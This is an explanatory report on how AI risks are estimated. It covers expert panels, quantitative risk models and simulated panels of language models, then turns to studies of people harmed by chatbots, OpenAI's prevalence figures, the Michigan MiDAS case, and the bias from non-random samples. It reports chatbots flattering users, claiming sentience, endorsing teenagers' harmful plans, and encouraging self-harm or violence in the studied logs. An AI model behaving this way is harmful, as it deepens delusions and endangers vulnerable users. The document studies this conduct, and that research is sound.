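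Performance weights should be tested on questions that weren't used to set them, because otherwise the best scorers will automatically look good. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this for 14 of Cooke's studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in only nine, which could easily be chance. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on 33 newer studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26, which is unlikely to be chance, although Cooke was testing his own method.

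The gain from performance weighting can also be small. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates of sea-level rise from 22 ice-sheet specialists, combined using Cooke's method. Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed the data and found that for 2050 under high warming, the performance-weighted median was about the same as the equal-weight one. Twenty or so test questions give little evidence of how good a person's judgement is, and whoever chooses the questions partly decides whose opinion counts. Equal weights are a reasonable default unless the test questions closely resemble the real ones.

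### Test questions for a risk with no history

That condition is hard to meet for new AI risks. An ice-sheet specialist can answer test questions about measurements she hasn't yet seen, but there are no comparable records of AI-assisted epidemics or escaped models. The nearest substitutes are questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the next model's score on a standard test, the number of incidents reported next quarter, or the result of a trial in which people attempt a task with or without AI. But an expert who predicts test scores well may still know little about how criminals choose their targets.

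The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has the best evidence on how well experts answer such questions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments) forecast short-term events and catastrophes up to 2100. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 per cent.

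By mid-2025 the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts, and it published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI's performance. On four questions about AI's results in tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their AI had done so.

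The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, but the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups across all settled questions. Participants had also overestimated progress in some climate technologies. The institute found little connection between a person's short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term, so the results don't show whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent is more accurate.

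Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked separately what would happen if AI reached a certain ability and when it would get there, two questions that experts often merge. It asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 skilled forecasters, about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected a model to reach that level after 2030, but when the test's makers then ran it, they found that a model released in April 2025 already had.

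This mistake about timing doesn't refute the 1.5 per cent, since a person can misjudge the speed of AI and still understand epidemics. But if a panel gives only one overall figure for the next five years, readers can't tell whether an error about the speed of AI has affected it.

### The 272 experts

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, published by Saeri and colleagues in June 2026, collected judgements from 272 experts with work experience or publications in the field. They recruited through a public self-nomination form and a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. The first round took place in September 2025 and the third in November, and 214 people (79 per cent) completed all three. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, so the panel mostly reflects outsiders' views.

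The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals, but rated only those they said they knew about. The number rating each risk therefore ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163, for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new AI-specific precautions and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. Between rounds they saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers, with summaries, at least some of which AI wrote.

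On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if no new precautions were taken. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent. With pragmatic precautions, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

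A "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a harm to society such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that these criteria may not be equivalent, and that two experts rating the same risk may have imagined different disasters. They also deliberately left the precautions undefined, so part of the difference between the two scenarios may reflect different ideas of what governments would do.

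The percentages are averages, so they may not match any expert's answer. If 64 out of 80 experts said 5 per cent and the other 16 said 85, the mean would be 21 per cent. The real answers were probably less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was. The risks also shouldn't be added up, because they may be related. With 18 independent risks of 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent, but it would be only 10 per cent if one underlying event would trigger them all. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

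Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Without this qualification, a headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes, though the sentence below it attributes this to the experts. The researchers also compare the 10 per cent with thresholds used in fields such as dam safety and conclude that it would count as intolerable. That comparison requires the figures to be roughly right as probabilities, which the researchers don't claim in the footnote.

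The experts' estimates may be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, perhaps because they were worried. The researchers also warn that specialists may be especially concerned about their own field, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms only "within an order of magnitude", so a 20 per cent estimate could be 2 per cent elsewhere. But some figures may be too low if the experts underestimated the speed of AI progress, as their counterparts did in 2022.

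The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a general tendency to overstate would affect all the risks. But the ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, and twentieth in the severity ratings, which only experts who claimed knowledge of that risk could give.

### An interval without a random draw

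Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval for each figure, such as 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. They calculated this interval by bootstrapping. Roughly, a computer draws 84 answers at random from those of the 84 experts who rated this risk, allowing repeats, and takes the mean. It does this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the means.

The 84 were not a random sample of all qualified specialists, so using the interval to estimate the mean of all those specialists requires an argument that the people who took part resemble those who didn't. The interval does show how much the result depends on particular members of the panel. A wide interval means that a few people with unusual answers could shift the mean. For false information, the average was 12.8 per cent and the interval ran from 8.9 to 18.1, so a slightly different mix of the same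 kind of people could have put it below the 10 per cent line, which makes the count of 18 less firm than it looks.

The interval doesn't measure how far the experts are from the truth. If all 84 had answered exactly 20 per cent, its width would have been zero, even if the real chance were 1 per cent. Recruiting four times as many similar people would roughly halve its width without correcting any error they share. The rounds also make the interval harder to interpret, because by November the experts had seen each other's answers twice and were no longer 84 independent judges. The study's supplement labels these "credible intervals", a term normally used for ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability, which resampling the panel can't provide.

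### Trying the system before rating it

The 272 experts rated general categories of risk and did not have to examine a particular system first. For some questions, a specialist can do that. In a study published in *JMIR Mental Health* in 2025, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. He presented each with three fictional teenagers in distress, who each asked it to support two harmful or unwise plans. The chatbots endorsed the plan in 19 of the 60 cases (32 per cent). Four of the ten endorsed at least half of the plans, and none opposed all six.

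Other specialists can repeat these conversations and dispute the ratings, which they can't do with a colleague's general impression of chatbots. The study is strong evidence that the hazard exists, but the 32 per cent rate depends on which plans Clark wrote. Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, and none supported a teenager's wish to try cocaine. With more plans like the first, the rate would have been much higher. To learn how often this happens to real teenagers, a researcher would need to know what they ask chatbots.

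### From test scores to estimates of damage

Developers run many tests of what their models can do, but the scores don't measure risk directly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses expert panels to estimate risk from them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have mainly applied it to cybercrime. They break a scenario into the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage when it does. They first estimate these quantities for crime committed without AI, using historical data where they can.

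The researchers then elicit the experts' estimates using IDEA. They take a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for testing AI models), rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine a model that can reliably do everything up to that task and nothing much harder, and to estimate each part of the scenario if criminals had that model. The answers form a curve from benchmark score to risk, so when a new model comes out, researchers can look up the risk for its score instead of convening another panel.

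Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, that an attempt has to pass three steps with chances of 50, 40 and 25 per cent, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The chance of passing all three steps is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.05,$$

so 200 attempts produce ten successes and $5 million of damage. If a model raised the chance of passing each step by a fifth, to 60, 48 and 30 per cent, the overall chance would be 8.6 per cent and the damage $8.6 million, a rise of 73 per cent. The same multiplication applies to mistakes. If the experts are a fifth too high on every step, the final figure is 73 per cent too high.

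Murray and colleagues weight all experts equally. In each run, a computer simulation picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that person's estimates, so each expert's answers stay together. The experts do calibration exercises as training, but their weights do not depend on test-question scores. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field, and few such people exist.

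The main difficulty is checking the results. In one experiment, the researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests he read them carefully, but a reviewer can spot an implausible number without being able to supply an accurate one. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth for their estimates, and would like to predict the results of controlled trials before the trials take place.

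Separate panels of experts can give quite different answers to the same questions. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts answered the same questions about how far AI would help someone write malicious software. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on a typical question. If only one group had been consulted, readers would not have known about this disagreement.

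In 2026 a workshop of 22 specialists discussed the wider problems with this kind of modelling. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no agreement on current best practice, even though the EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods. The co-authors include several SaferAI staff, among them Murray, so the criticism does not come from SaferAI's rivals.

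One of their doubts is about the scenarios. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, then ask experts how likely each one is. Nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose AI system, because it works in open-ended surroundings. Specialists also disagree about which chain of events to model for catastrophic risks. A panel can estimate every step of a scenario perfectly and still miss the way the harm actually happens. Jackson and colleagues also list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from domain experts as an obstacle, which is related to the lack of test questions for Cooke's method.

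### Panels made of language models

Since suitable experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Murray and colleagues had a model answer as each of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, using detailed profiles, and averaged the answers. Lorenz and Fritz simulated the whole Delphi procedure. Five copies of a model with different profiles gave estimates and reasons, another acted as facilitator, and the five then revised their answers.

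Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy with something close to Cooke's test questions. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. The two leading models they used, both from 2025, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The accuracy largely disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were evidently using knowledge about particular systems.

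Human experts could take the same test, which would be a practical source of seed questions. But it is much easier to estimate how a known type of system will score on a known benchmark than how many criminals will take up ransomware because of AI. The simulated panels also matched human panels best on questions close to familiar baselines, and diverged from them on long-range questions and open-ended counts such as the number of attackers. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while a human panel of the same size gave 120.

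The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. In the ransomware study, their estimates depended more on the underlying model than on the expert profile. Profiles running on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round and by 0.5 points after the simulated discussion. Running the same profile on a different model changed the estimate by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A panel of five profiles on one model is therefore closer to one expert asked five times, and its agreement shouldn't count as agreement among specialists. An outside body that used a developer's own model to estimate that model's risks would also have to consider whether training had affected the answers.

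Simulated panels are more convincing as a way to test questions before a human panel answers them. In one question from the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay, with payments of about $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts started from the product of these figures, about $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the confusion by reading the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. One of the models then came within 6 per cent of the human median. A researcher who does this before the first round can fix an ambiguous question in an afternoon, rather than discover the problem after using three months of specialists' time.

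## What can people harmed by an AI system tell us?

An expert panel can only rate the chains of events that somebody has thought to describe to it. In early 2025, few panels would have considered one in which a man asks a chatbot about the number pi and ends up contacting government agencies about a threat to encryption. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that this happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, in May 2025. When he objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT told him that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and that the chatbot was sentient. He stopped believing this after he took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible.

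Brooks can describe the whole sequence, including what he did away from the screen. Since the summer of 2025, researchers have collected chat logs, interviews and written reports from people like him.

### How the cases reached researchers

Many of the cases came through the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson founded and Brooks joined early on. According to Futurism, early participants arrived through Reddit discussions and the project's online form. By January 2026 the group had around 200 members, some of them relatives and friends of the people affected (WAER, 2026).

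How people come to report harm affects how severe the problem looks. Early on, Brisson messaged about 25 Reddit users, and about ten replied. According to WAER, six of those ten cases involved a death or a hospital stay. The project later gathered 185 usable reports through its form, and at most 23 per cent mention either.

Press coverage also brings in new cases. A man called James was still trying to rescue "his" chatbot when he read about Brooks in The New York Times and recognised his own story. The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026) describes Tom Millar, a former prison officer who had spent up to 16 hours a day on grand theories of physics with ChatGPT before he read about another Canadian's similar experience. A Pulitzer Center article describes Jim, who used the chatbot Grok and came across the group in his new phone's news feed after he had recovered. People tend to come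 forward when they see themselves in a published story, so the stories already in print influence which cases turn up next. Someone a chatbot harmed in a quite different way might never think to contact the group.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), is the closest study of such conversations. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they ran a survey asking volunteers for their transcripts, and publicised it through social media, press coverage and word of mouth. The Human Line Project passed on further logs, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the study, recruits participants with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?"

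The researchers excluded at least eight logs that were not in English, were hard to process (image files, for example) or showed no sign of delusions. They kept 19 people's logs, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A delusion, in the psychiatric definition they quote, is a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. All 19 logs contain delusional thinking because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of it.

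The team read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes and refined them to 28, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". A language model then labelled the 391,562 messages, which were too many to label by hand, and the researchers checked 560 of its labels. The model matched the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar measure. The model's kappa was 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so its counts for that code are nearly useless.

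For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message that the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed the false alarms, but nobody searched the unflagged messages for cases the model had missed.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, though Moore and colleagues note that such messages could cause long conversations or result from them.

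The chatbots responded inconsistently to crises. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33 and 17 per cent. The lower figure may be an error, since it matches the rounded rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence, 16.7 per cent.

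Logs also preserve the order of events, which a user may misremember. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who described a similar drift. They often started with practical tasks, moved on to emotional support or an ambitious joint project, and then changed their minds about what the chatbot was. Some then lost sleep or money, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. A test that scores one reply at a time would hardly show these consequences.

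### 185 written reports

The second large collection covers more people, with much less detail about each. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed reports submitted to the Human Line Project's form between August 2025 and February 2026. They removed duplicates, empty entries and reports with too little detail from 237 submissions, leaving 95 reports from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

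Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third settled disagreements. The raters judged delusions to be present in 102 reports (55 per cent). The pairs had agreed on 71 per cent of reports before the third rater was involved, with a kappa of 0.52. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts written afterwards often don't reveal how firmly the person held a belief. Another pair of clinicians could well have reached a different total.

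Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital, 31 had lost a job and 61 described the breakdown of a relationship. Four second-hand reports described a suicide. Users and the people around them gave noticeably different accounts:

| Feature present in the report | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
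| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

Part of the gap exists because the two groups see different things. A wife notices that her husband has stopped seeing friends, but she probably hasn't read the conversation in which a chatbot urged him to do something dangerous. People in the middle of a delusion are poor judges of whether they have one. The difference in the last row is an artefact of the form for relatives, which did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 9 per cent are cases where somebody mentioned one anyway. Second-hand reports may also describe more severe cases, since a family is more likely to seek help after a disaster.

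Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and it also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. Either change could have contributed. But use was growing too, and a form that opened in August 2025 would collect many recent cases anyway, so the dates are a reason to investigate the update but don't show that it contributed.

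### Turning logs into a test

Developers had not been testing for much of this. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. Outsiders used the logs to build a more realistic test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026).

The researchers took 589 different passages of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users' logs, choosing ones in which the chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, and removed or replaced identifying details. For each user message in a passage, they gave the model under test the real conversation up to that point and recorded its reply, which another model scored. Each trial used the original transcript, so the tested model's earlier replies did not affect later ones.

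Every model tested behaved better in most respects than the chatbots in the original transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing an impossible belief, in 15.6 per cent of trials, compared with 86.2 per cent in the transcripts. Much of that difference is not due to GPT-5.4, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed these behaviours in only 50.3 per cent of trials when the researchers ran it again on the same passages. They had picked the passages for being harmful, and a model will usually do better when rerun on the passages where it did worst. The original chatbots may also have had memories and instructions that the replay left out. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3 and 15.6 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

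There were signs in the logs that safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the test supported this too. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before a passage, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Most tests don't include that much history, and many of the users who reported harm had been talking to a chatbot for months.

DelusionEval covers the troubles of only 18 people, who contributed between 3 and 99 passages each. Its creators warn that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe. Since the model's replies never reach a person, the test can't show whether a better answer would have helped.

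### 185 out of how many?

Reports from people harmed by an AI system can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many harmed people stayed silent. The incidents that pilots report to NASA have the same limitation, and so do searches of social media. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) used 73 keywords to find relevant posts, some of which were about the writer's friends. Such a search finds only people who post and who use the expected words.

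The best-known denominator comes from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, with some overlap between the groups. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the first estimate alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07 per cent of that number would be about 560,000 people a week, or roughly 3,000 for each of the 185 reports.

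Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT has made delusional. Of the 185 reports, 126 involved ChatGPT, or about one for every six million weekly users. OpenAI's estimate is one in 1,400, more than 4,000 times higher. The rate from the reports is far too low, because few harmed people will have heard of the form. OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT. OpenAI's system might also have missed Brooks, who spent much of the time calmly discussing mathematics.

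The estimate has a statistical weakness too. Let $p$ be the true share of users with the signs, $r$ the share of those users that the detection system catches, and $q$ the share of all other users that it wrongly flags. The share of users flagged is

$$f = rp + q(1-p).$$

If one user in 10,000 has the signs (about 80,000 people a week), and the system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of everyone else, then $f$ is 0.07 per cent and nearly nine in ten flags are false. But $f$ is also 0.07 per cent if 0.14 per cent of users have the signs (about 1.1 million people a week) and the system catches half of them with no false alarms.

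OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It may have corrected for errors, but it published no error rates with the estimate, and outsiders cannot examine the conversations. It also expects to change its methods, so a lower number next year might not mean that fewer people were in trouble.

The weekly rate also leaves the yearly rate uncertain. Over a year, 0.07 per cent of users would be affected if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6 per cent if different people did each week.

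### The other half of the table

The second limit is that reports from harmed people alone don't show what caused the harm, even if every harmed person files one. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. That does not show that such claims drive people into delusions, because the researchers included only people who had come to harm. This problem is called selection on the outcome.

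Suppose a study has logs from 100 harmed users, and the chatbot behaved in a certain way in 90 of them:

| | Behaviour in the log | No such behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmed users | 90 | 10 |
| 100 unharmed users | ? | ? |

Whether the behaviour is linked to harm depends on how its 90 per cent rate among harmed users compares with its rate among unharmed users, in the second row. If it also appears in 90 of the 100 unharmed users' logs, it has no connection with harm. If it appears in 30, the odds of finding it are 21 times as high among harmed users, from $(90 \times 70)/(10 \times 30)$. When harm is rare, this ratio is close to how many times as likely harm is for users who encounter the behaviour as for those who don't. If it appears in 97, the behaviour is more common among unharmed users.

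A strong link between a behaviour and harm would not show that the behaviour caused the harm, because the heaviest users see more of everything a chatbot does. Even with a factor of 21, the risk to any one user could be small. If one in 10,000 users were harmed, the rate among those who encountered the behaviour would be about one in 3,300.

Moore and colleagues write that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot identify delusional conversations. They also ask companies to share borderline cases in which worrying use did not lead to reported harm, which would help to fill the second row. Developers hold millions of ordinary conversations. Stephen (2026), a columnist, quotes a news report on researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto who examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare cases of "reality distortion". But a developer's logs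 rarely record whether the user later lost a job or recovered after a week, and the support group has outcomes only for people who came to harm.

A simulation can compare what happens with and without a suspected cause of harm. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), starting from none. The rate of catastrophic delusional spirals rose with sycophancy and reached one half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. This makes it plausible that sycophancy causes such spirals in real users, though the simulated users follow an equation and real people may not.

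### Who doesn't report, and what it costs those who do

Some of the worst-affected people cannot report at all. Someone else has to report for those who have died, and a person who had driven everyone away may have nobody to do it. Brooks described feeling shame and embarrassment, which may keep others quiet. Many people who still believe in their discovery see nothing to report. Psychiatric records can include some of these people. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role, though only people who had reached a psychiatrist could be included.

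Some regions are nearly absent too. Of the 185 reports, 127 came from North America, three from Asia and one from Africa. The chat-log study dropped non-English conversations, so the two studies contain almost nothing about how chatbots respond to delusions in languages such as Hindi. Reweighting can't help with a group that has no members in the sample. The next section considers how far reweighting can repair gaps like these.

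Researchers can check chat logs better than reports. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events around the conversations. Nobody verified the 185 reports or the diagnoses in them. The Human Line Project removed names and contact details before sharing the reports, which protected people's privacy but prevented the clinicians from contacting them with questions.

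Several of those involved have a stake in the findings. Brisson is a co-author of the study of 185 reports, although researchers at King's College London coded the reports independently. Brooks moderates the support group while suing OpenAI, as The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes, and he helped connect the chat-log researchers with participants. OpenAI and Google both contributed money to that study. None of this invalidates the transcripts, but it is a good reason for an unconnected group to recruit the next set of participants.

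The studies also overlap, so when they agree, it is partly because they draw on some of the same participants. DelusionEval reuses the logs of 18 of the same people, and Moore and colleagues say they interviewed many of the 19 in parallel work. Some may also be among the 185, but nobody can count them because the names were removed.

Witnesses have to go over painful experiences repeatedly, and Brooks called his the most traumatic thing in his life. The chat-log survey eased this burden by making every question optional, and the Human Line Project passed on its logs without any demographic information. The researchers have these details for only four of the 19 users. Consent is harder when the report is about someone else. A mother can agree to describe her son's breakdown, but he may not know that she has, and a log can contain secrets about friends who were never asked. The DelusionEval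 team did not release longer stretches of conversation because it could not reliably anonymise them.

### When somebody kept the register

An older case outside mental health shows how much it helps to know the total number of cases. From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people claiming benefits. MiDAS applied automated rules and was nothing like a chatbot. It compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they differed, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't reply, MiDAS could automatically make a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some people found out only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

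These people were not recruited by researchers but had sought legal help, including from legal aid clinics and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit non-profit that joined a federal lawsuit in 2015. Their accounts showed how the system treated the people it accused. Some never received the accusation, and their failure to reply was treated as guilt. But most people who go to a lawyer believe the state is wrong, so these accounts could not show how often it was.

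The agency's records could show how often MiDAS was wrong, because they contained every decision. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that reviewers had found 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made alone to be wrong, and 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which a human had played some part. The chatbot studies lack a comparison group like this second one. Its lower error rate suggests that human involvement helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. People accused after a human had looked at their case still had good reason to complain, and a study of fully automated decisions alone would have missed them.

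## Can a non-random sample be corrected to match all users?

Michigan's agency had a record of every fraud finding, so reviewers could count the wrong ones. Nobody has a comparable record of how chatbots affect their users. A developer that wants a figure for all its users usually has to start with volunteers' answers and then try to correct for everyone who didn't reply.

### How far off volunteers can be

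The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the error in a sample's average in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). Give everyone in a population of $N$ people an answer $G$, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let $\bar G_N$ be the average over all of them and $\bar G_n$ the average over the $n$ people who took part. Then

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

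Here $f = n/N$ is the share of the population that took part, so the middle term is zero if everyone takes part and large if few people do. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much people's answers differ. For a yes-or-no question, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the population that would say yes. The correlation $\rho$ is between a person's answer and whether they took part, across the whole population. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part.

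The formula follows from algebra alone. Let $R$ be 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is the population average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$. Subtracting $\bar G_N$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$, and that covariance equals $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The formula therefore holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

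Anthropic's largest survey of its users is a good case for testing such a correction. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 26.7 per cent worried about unreliable answers, 22.3 per cent about jobs and the economy, 10.8 per cent about AI that is too agreeable and 6.7 per cent about existential risk.

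Suppose that Claude had 100 million users, that 30 per cent of them had a certain worry, and that $\rho$ was 0.005. All three numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example. With 81,000 volunteers, $f$ is 0.00081, the middle term is 35.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.458, so the error is

$$0.005 \times 35.1 \times 0.458 \approx 0.08.$$

The survey estimate would be 38 per cent instead of 30. A random sample of only 32 people would typically be off by about the same amount.

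In this example, a correlation of 0.005 between being worried and taking part means that about ten in every 10,000 worried users took part, compared with about seven in every 10,000 of the others. Random sampling also produces a correlation by chance, but with 100 million people it would typically be about 0.0001, or 50 times smaller.

The usual margin of error for 81,000 people is 0.3 percentage points. A researcher who used it here would report 38 per cent, plus or minus 0.3, and miss the truth by 8 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Sending reminders wouldn't necessarily help. If Anthropic had got four times as many volunteers, but worried users had still been 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, the survey would still have reported 38 per cent.

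The sample could also understate worry. Anthropic notes that its interviewees were active users who had found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and that the interview asked about their hopes before their concerns. It also thinks Claude.ai users are probably early adopters. If these things made worried people less likely to take part, and $\rho$ were −0.005, a true share of 30 per cent would appear as 22 per cent.

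Researchers cannot calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. They also need to know the true answer for the whole population. After the 2016 US presidential election, Meng compared the result with a large pre-election survey and found a $\rho$ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that size, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

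### Large surveys against official counts

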